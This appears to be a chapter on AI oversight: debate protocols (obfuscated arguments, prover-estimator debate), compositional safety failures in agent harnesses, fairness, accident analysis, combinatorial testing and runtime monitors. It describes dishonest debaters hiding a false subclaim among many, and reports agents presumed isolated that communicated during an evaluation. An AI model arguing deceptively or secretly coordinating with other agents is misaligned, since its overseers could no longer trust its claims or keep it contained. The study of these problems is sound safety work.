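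Debate helped in three of the five pairs of critic and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. But these were also the most capable pairs, so five pairs are too few to show that these conditions explain the difference.

A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing. This is useful for anyone who wants a check that takes little work, but it means the improvement didn't come from narrowing a dispute to an easy question. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether debate would work on problems far beyond the judge's ability.

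Results with human judges are more encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covers five experiments with 507 people, in which debate helped participants correct their judgements on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. In more than 40 experiments with weaker language models as judges, results ranged from significant improvements to lower accuracy.

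### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions, with people in every role, and found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. In one tactic, a debater makes only true statements that together give a false impression, as the summary of the coffee-machine lease did. To counter this, they let the opponent challenge the inference from the statements as well as the statements themselves. To stop debaters from changing what an ambiguous statement meant, they let the opponent question a copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued.

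They had no remedy for **obfuscated arguments**, in which a debater divides a false conclusion into many plausible subclaims, at least one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. To build one, the dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that would support her answer and has about an even chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. She asserts it, then defends it in the same way. After many repetitions, she has probably asserted several false subclaims without knowing which ones.

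Suppose an argument depends on all of its 100 subclaims, but exactly one is false. If there is no evidence about which one, each looks 99% likely to be true. An opponent who has to pick the false one has a 1% chance of being right. A judge who checks ten at random has a 10% chance of finding it, and would have to check 95 for a 95% chance.

The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because a sound one can look the same. If all 100 subclaims are true, a dishonest opponent can still say there must be a mistake somewhere. In both cases, one side says the argument is sound, the other says it contains a flaw but can't locate it, and nearly every subclaim the judge checks is true.

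Barnes and Christiano give an example from cryptography, the 617-digit number RSA-2048. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can choose some number *X* and split the claim into two subclaims, that it has no prime factor below *X* and that it has none above *X*. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but can't say which without finding out where the factors lie. The honest side might still persuade the judge that a proof of the quick test is much easier to check than a search for factors. In the physics arguments, the honest side had no such option.

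The judge also couldn't treat length as a sign of dishonesty, because two honest arguments about physics already had about 30 subclaims each when less than half written out. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a single leaf to side with the honest debater on it, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable. They concluded that debate can be trusted only if the argument is small enough to search for flaws at random, or so robust that it takes many flaws to make it wrong.

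An earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the entire argument. In the code review, the author would have to explain every part of the program in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. This gives up the main advantage of checking only one path.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' newer protocol is called **prover-estimator debate**. Alice, the prover, defends an answer, and Bob, the estimator, only judges how likely claims are to be true. The opponent no longer has to find the flaw.

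1. Alice says whether the main claim is true or false, and Bob gives a probability that it is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, then divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A fixed rule calculates what these probabilities imply for the claim above. If the result differs from Bob's previous estimate in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses them.
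5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.
6. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. Alice gains or loses points according to how far Bob's estimate was from that verdict, and whether she had predicted the direction.

Alice also starts with a small reward, which is larger on average if Bob gives her answer a high probability. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise every round, so a contradiction that Alice exposes late is worth more than anything she lost earlier.

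In the obfuscated argument with 100 subclaims, Bob can say that the main claim is certainly false because exactly one subclaim is false, and give each subclaim a probability of 99%. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the fixed rule. If she picks a subclaim and says that 99% is too low, she will gain 0.01 points in 99 cases out of 100 and lose 0.99 in the other. Her average gain is

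0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Alice does no better by saying that 99% is too high. She doesn't know where the flaw is, and she can't beat Bob's estimates without knowing that.

If Alice is honest, Bob can't win by being stubborn. Suppose a program works, and Alice offers three tests as evidence, any two of which would be enough. All three pass. The stakes rise by a factor of 1.5 each round, so the opening reward is at most 0.44, the fixed rule's result counts for 0.67 times the difference, and the judge's verdict counts in full.

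| Bob's estimates | Opening reward | Fixed rule | Judge's verdict | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the program and for every test | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 20% for the program, then 100% for every test | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 20% for the program, then 47% for every test | 0.09 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

In the second row, Bob contradicts himself. In the third, he avoids the contradiction by underestimating the tests, but Alice picks one and the judge finds that it passes. To stay consistent with 20%, he has to give at least one test a probability of 47% or less, so he can't avoid both penalties and does best by being honest from the start.

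### What the protocol guarantees

The second guarantee below holds for any argument, but the first requires **stability**, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't cause a large error about the main claim. Let *z* be a list of answers to the subclaims, *z*\* the list of correct answers, and *M*(*z*) the answer to the main claim that follows from *z*. A division is *ρ*-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for each subclaim is within *ε* of the truth,

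P(*M*(*z*) ≠ *M*(*z*\*)) ≤ *ρε*

The probability follows from Bob's estimates, so an error of *ε* about the subclaims can become an error of up to *ρε* about the claim above. The three tests have a *ρ* of 1.5, so the stakes in the example rise by that factor.

If *d* is the number of times the debate divides a claim, the two guarantees are:

- **Completeness.** If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her divisions are *ρ*-stable, she has a strategy that earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) points on average, whatever Bob does.
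- **Soundness.** For any strategy of Alice's, Bob has one that keeps her average reward below P(Alice's answer is right)/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*. Here *η* can be as small as one likes, but a smaller *η* requires more computation from Bob.

An Alice who is always right can earn the full amount, while one who is right half the time can be held to about half of it, so training her to win should favour right answers. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable argument can make the protocol less useful but can't help Alice win with a false claim.

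Both guarantees concern averages over many debates, so a single debate may have the wrong outcome. The limit on Bob's computation grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each division. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. An argument with 100 subclaims would therefore have to be divided in stages, with only a few subclaims at each stage.

The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because its definition of stability limited the errors in Bob's conditional probabilities, which give the chance that a subclaim is true once the answers to earlier ones are known. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake. The July 2026 version limits the error in each subclaim's overall, or marginal, probability instead.

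Suppose Bob gives each of the three tests a 10% chance of failing. If he treats the failures as independent, the chance that at least two fail is only 2.8%. If he instead says that the tests fail only in pairs, with a 5% chance for each pair, that chance rises to 15%. Each test's overall probability is still off by only 10 points, but the chance that the second test fails, given that the first has failed, is 50%. A 10-point limit on conditional errors would therefore have excluded these estimates. The new definition includes them, so it covers errors that Bob arranges to occur together.

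### True arguments that it rejects

The protocol suits claims with several independent pieces of evidence, because a few mistakes don't overturn them. Suppose a claim has nine true subclaims. If any five are enough to establish it, *ρ* is 1.8. If all nine are needed, *ρ* is 9, because Bob can give each subclaim a small chance of being the only false one. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as *ρ^d*. With five levels of division, that is about 19 debates in the first case and 59,049 in the second. The second case is no better than choosing subclaims at random.

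Long chains of reasoning are therefore a problem even when every step is right. If Alice has a correct proof with 100 steps, Bob can again say that exactly one step is false and give each a 99% probability of being true. Alice picks a step, the judge confirms it, and she gains 0.01 points. A dishonest Alice would gain the same amount 99 times out of 100. The protocol can't efficiently distinguish an honest Alice from a dishonest one, so it rejects both.

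*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the first version. In a discussion of the paper, Barnes praised the theory but said it didn't solve the examples in which she had originally found the problem. For her, the difficulty had always been to accept long honest arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones, since anyone can be safe by rejecting both. The corrected definition lets errors grow from level to level, unlike the version she discussed, but it still can't handle arguments that need every step.

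Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling such arguments separately. Debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. For the uncertain claims, the judge would still have to know that the pieces of evidence are independent. For example, three reports that a bridge is safe may all rely on the same faulty measurement. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how often people can find independent evidence in practice.

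### From a theorem to a working method

The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs the correct answers. In practice, training would have to find such a strategy without them. The theory also assumes that Alice and Bob have similar knowledge and abilities. In the 2025 discussion, Irving acknowledged that a much stronger Alice might lead the debate in ways that Bob couldn't defend against. Systematic errors by human judges can also undermine the result, because the last round relies on their verdict.

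Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with models. Elasky and colleagues' test doesn't supply the missing evidence, because their critic agreed or disagreed with a whole solution instead of estimating probabilities for subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend that experimenters give the two debaters different roles, ask for explicit probabilities, and update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces a strong opponent. Barnes would like experiments with well-trained human judges that test whether debate leads to the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats another method by a statistically significant margin.

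## Failures that appear only in combination

Suppose a company uses two AI agents. One can read salary records but can't send anything outside the company, while the other can send email to anyone but can't open the records. An evaluator who checks each agent separately will correctly find that neither can leak salaries on its own. But if the first agent can pass text to the second, the two together can leak the salaries.

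### Two harmless capabilities

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces such cases to three capabilities. Two of them, *u*₁ and *u*₂, are harmless, and the third, *f*, is forbidden. The only rule is that having both *u*₁ and *u*₂ makes *f* possible. If cl(*A*) stands for everything that a set of capabilities *A* leads to, then

cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}

cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}

cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}

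In the company, *u*₁ is reading the records, *u*₂ is sending email and *f* is leaking salaries.

This can't happen if every rule has a single precondition. Suppose a team of agents can reach *f*. Each capability they gained along the way came from one earlier capability, so *f* traces back through a chain to something that one member could do from the start. That member could have followed the whole chain alone, so it was already unsafe. A team of safe agents is therefore always safe, and checking them one at a time is enough. This can fail if even one rule has two preconditions.

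The forbidden result here needs both capabilities, so adding only one does not produce it. In the card-number filter, by contrast, removing one detector changed nothing because the other was enough.

If engineers know all the rules, they can solve the problem by checking the combined set of capabilities. A program gives each rule a counter of the preconditions not yet met. Whenever the team gains a capability, the program lowers the counter of every rule that needs it, and when a counter reaches zero, the team also gains that rule's result. For *n* capabilities and *m* rules with at most *k* preconditions each, this takes time at most proportional to *n* + *mk*. With 1,000 capabilities and 10,000 rules of three preconditions, that is about 31,000 steps. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied for decades how people can combine permissions to gain access they shouldn't have.

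If the list of rules leaves out one that leads to *f*, the program will report that a dangerous set is safe. Engineers can write down what a payment service will accept, but nobody has a complete list of what a language model can do with the information and tools it receives. For example, it might work out someone's salary from budget notes that contain no salaries.

### Updates that are safe alone and unsafe together

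A **harness** is the software around a language model that controls its inputs, memory and available actions. Some agents now update their own harnesses from experience, such as by saving notes to memory, revising their standing instructions or adding tools. Developers can test each update before accepting it, but accepted updates stay in place and can affect one another later.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, illustrate the danger with an agent that manages bank accounts. One update adds Bob to a group of authorised people, and a second gives that group access to another account. Each update is harmless alone, but together they let Bob use the account.

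To find out whether this happens in practice, the researchers gave an agent based on Qwen3-32B tasks from three collections of safety tests. The updates came from existing methods for improving agents automatically and were not designed to cause harm. For each pair of updates, the agent handled the same request with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. A pair was eligible only if the agent was safe in the first three cases and could still do its task with either update alone. The researchers counted a failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates.

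Three updates, each on or off, give eight configurations. A triple was eligible only if the seven configurations with fewer updates all passed: the original harness, each update alone, and each pair.

| Collection of tests | Failures among eligible pairs | Failures among eligible triples |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Too few to study |
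| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

In total, 43 pairs and 18 triples failed. An evaluator who had tested every update and every pair would still have approved all 18 triples.

These figures show that such failures occur without an attacker, but they don't show how common they are. All the AgentDojo pairs came from 60 versions of one banking request and included the same new tool, so the 22 failures may have only a few separate causes. Language models can also behave differently from one run to the next. If an agent broke a rule in 5% of runs regardless of its updates, about 5% of eligible pairs would look like failures of combination. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by inspecting the agent's actions for evidence that the violation depended on both updates.

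### Fair decisions that combine unfairly

Sometimes every part has a desirable property and the whole lacks it. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, study a definition of fairness under which people who are similar for some purpose must have similar chances of a given outcome. If *p*ᵤ and *p*ᵥ are the chances of two people *u* and *v*, and *D*(*u*, *v*) measures how much they differ for that purpose, a fair decision process satisfies

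|*p*ᵤ − *p*ᵥ| ≤ *D*(*u*, *v*)

Suppose a website has space for one advert. Ann and Beth are equally qualified for a job, so an employer bids to show each of them its advert with a probability of 50%. A shop bids for Ann with a probability of 80% and for Beth with a probability of 20%, because Ann is more likely to buy household goods. Both advertisers treat the women fairly for their own purposes. But if the shop wins whenever both bid, the chances of seeing the job advert are

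Ann: (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 10%

Beth: (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 40%

Changing the rule for who wins when both advertisers bid doesn't remove the problem in general. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any such rule, and any two purposes for which people differ, some pair of advertisers that are each fair alone will produce unfair results together. They add that researchers have observed this effect in real online advertising.

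One solution is for the website to choose an advertiser at random before it looks at who the visitor is, and let only that advertiser bid. If each advertiser gets half of the visits, each woman has a 25% chance of seeing the job advert. Neither advertiser has to change how it bids or know about the other. However, the space stays empty more often, on 35% of Ann's visits instead of 10%.

Small permitted differences can also add up when nobody is competing for the same space. Suppose the definition allows two applicants' chances of admission to differ by up to 10 percentage points, and each of five colleges accepts one applicant with probability 20% and the other with probability 10%. If the colleges decide independently, the applicants' chances of getting at least one place are 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% and 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. That is a gap of 26 points, even though every college stays within the limit.

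Conversely, components that look unfair alone can sometimes form a fair system. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components without understanding the whole system can't safely establish whether the system is fair.

### Accidents in which every part works

The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety is a property of systems, not of components. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and produced false signals. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines too early, so the craft crashed. The legs had unfolded correctly, and the software had responded to the signals as its engineers intended.

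Dulac and colleagues give the simpler example of a valve in an industrial plant. Engineers can examine the valve alone to find out how reliably it opens, but not whether the plant is safe, because that depends on what the rest of the plant does when the valve opens.

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A chemical plant can produce chemicals very reliably while releasing toxic substances. An operator who ignores a faulty procedure is unreliable in the engineering sense but may prevent an accident.

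Most real accidents involve some failure as well as an unlucky combination. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the officer who normally checked them had left early to keep to the schedule. The captain couldn't see the doors and had no indicator light. The car deck had no dividing walls, so when the ship turned, the water on it flowed to one side. A few years earlier, a sister ship had crossed safely with its doors open. The people who designed the ship, built the harbour and planned the timetable had each made sensible decisions given what they knew, but they hadn't seen how those decisions affected one another.

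Component checks can still be useful if Leveson is right. Using assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers could have written down the assumption that the lander's legs send a signal only on touchdown, and comparing it with the legs' actual behaviour would have exposed the conflict. But someone studying the whole descent had to realise that the signals mattered before anyone could check a component for them.

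### What it costs to test combinations

If nobody knows which parts interact, evaluators could try every combination. The number of groups of *t* parts that one can choose from *n* is

C(*n*, *t*) = *n*! / (*t*!(*n* − *t*)!)

where *n*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Fifty parts form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and 230,300 groups of four. If each part can be on or off, every pair has four settings and every triple has eight, which makes 4,900 settings of pairs and 156,800 of triples. The 50 parts together have 2⁵⁰ settings, or about a million billion.

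Combinatorial testing needs far fewer tests than checking each combination separately, because each test covers many combinations at once. For example, three on/off switches form three pairs with four possible settings each, and four tests can cover all 12 of these settings.

| Test | Switch A | Switch B | Switch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
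| 4 | On | On | Off |

Whichever two switches one picks, all four of their settings appear somewhere in the table. Such a table is called a **covering array**. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give a formula for the fewest tests that cover every pair among *k* on/off parts. It is the smallest *n* for which

C(*n* − 1, ⌈*n*/2⌉) ≥ *k*

where ⌈*n*/2⌉ is half of *n*, rounded up. For 50 parts the answer is 9, because C(8, 5) is 56 while C(7, 4) is only 35. Other results in the survey show that 31 tests are enough to cover every triple.

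According to NIST, the number of tests grows in proportion to *v*ᵗ log *n*, where *v* is the number of values each part can take, *t* is the number of parts in each combination, and *n* is the total number of parts. Adding parts therefore requires few extra tests, but covering larger combinations quickly requires many more. *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems* (Kuhn, Simos and Kacker, 2019) gives an example with 34 switches, which have about 17 billion possible settings. Covering every combination of settings for every group of four switches takes 85 tests.

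The saving depends on the assumption that failures involve only a few factors. Of the software faults that Kuhn and colleagues describe from 15 years of medical device recalls, 96% needed only one or two conditions to trigger them. They found no failure that needed more than six conditions in any kind of software. They also tried the method on web-browser functions for which NIST already had 36,626 tests. Covering all pairs revealed 27 failures, and so did covering all triples. Covering all groups of four took only 1,818 tests and revealed all 72 failures that the full set had found.

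That result also shows the danger of stopping too soon, because a tester who saw no improvement from pairs to triples might have concluded that nothing was left to find. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) acknowledge that nobody can know in advance how many factors must combine to cause a failure. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the method "effectively exhaustive" within reason, but says it can't guarantee that every defect will be found.

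Most of this evidence comes from ordinary software with a limited number of settings. Testers can group more complicated inputs into types, such as short and long documents, but must then assume that the system treats inputs of the same type alike. This assumption may not hold for language models, because a small change in wording can change their answers.

Random behaviour requires more tests. If a dangerous combination causes harm in only 10% of runs, a tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. Running each of the 31 tests for triples 29 times would take 899 runs. That is feasible for many agents, but it would still miss much rarer harms.

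Combinatorial testing is also less suited to pieces inside a neural network. VPD found roughly 10,000 weight pieces in its small language model. These form about 50 million pairs, and by Lawrence and colleagues' formula only 17 tests would cover every on/off setting of each pair. But each test would remove about half of the pieces, so the network would probably fail almost every test, and evaluators couldn't tell which pairs were responsible.

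The method is better suited to harness updates, because engineers can list them and switch each one on or off. But an agent that keeps changing needs repeated testing. With ten versions each of its memory, instructions and tools, there are 1,300 ways to combine versions from at least two of these components. Adding one more version of any component creates another 120.

### Limiting interactions or catching them

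Engineers can avoid much of this testing by restricting how parts affect one another. Suppose they divide 50 parts into ten groups of five and let each group interact with the others only through one controlled channel. They then have to examine 100 pairs of parts within the groups and 45 pairs of groups, instead of 1,225 pairs of parts.

Dulac and colleagues credit this approach with making air traffic control safe. The sky is divided into sectors, and controllers manage how aircraft pass between them and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it causes a collision. However, close connections often make a system more capable or efficient. Preventing the company's first agent from passing text to the second would stop salaries from leaking by that route, but the two agents could no longer prepare letters about pay together.

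Narrow interfaces can protect against unpredicted interactions if the parts have no other way to affect one another. That condition may not hold. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents presumed isolated in a July 2026 evaluation had communicated.

Testing the assembled system can reveal interactions even if nobody knows which channels the parts use. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of retesting a harness after an update with two ways of checking an agent's actions during use. The table shows how many of the 43 unsafe pairs still caused a violation.

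| Safety measure | AgentDojo (22 unsafe pairs) | Agent-SafetyBench (2) | Agent Security Bench (19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest the whole harness | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Retest selected behaviour | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Check every action during use | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Check selected actions during use | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Retesting the whole harness removed all but 12 of the 43 failures, although it took 1,200 extra runs per update on AgentDojo. A test can miss a conflict between two updates when both are present but don't affect the same decision. The conflict then appears only when a later request causes both to affect one decision.

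Zhang and colleagues' method, in the last row, monitors for such moments. It keeps a list of combinations of updates that have already acted together or that a language model rates as likely to do so. When all the updates in a listed combination become active in the same decision, a checker examines the agent's action before it takes effect. The monitor left 3 of the 43 failures while checking 20 to 34% of actions. It added 20 to 33 seconds to each task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action, and the agent completed about as many tasks.

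However, the researchers tested the monitor only on pairs, not on the 18 unsafe triples. The monitor's checker also applied the same safety criteria that defined a violation in the tests, whereas in ordinary use nobody has a complete definition of harm. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the monitor checks at the right moments than that it would recognise an unfamiliar kind of harm.

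A monitor also needs enough time and information to intervene. To reject the false landing signal, a monitor on the Mars lander would have needed a separate way to tell that the craft was still in the air. Other problems don't show up in any single action. A monitor that examined each advert shown to Ann would find nothing wrong, because showing her a household advert is acceptable. Somebody would have to use records from the whole website to compare how often equally qualified people see the job advert.
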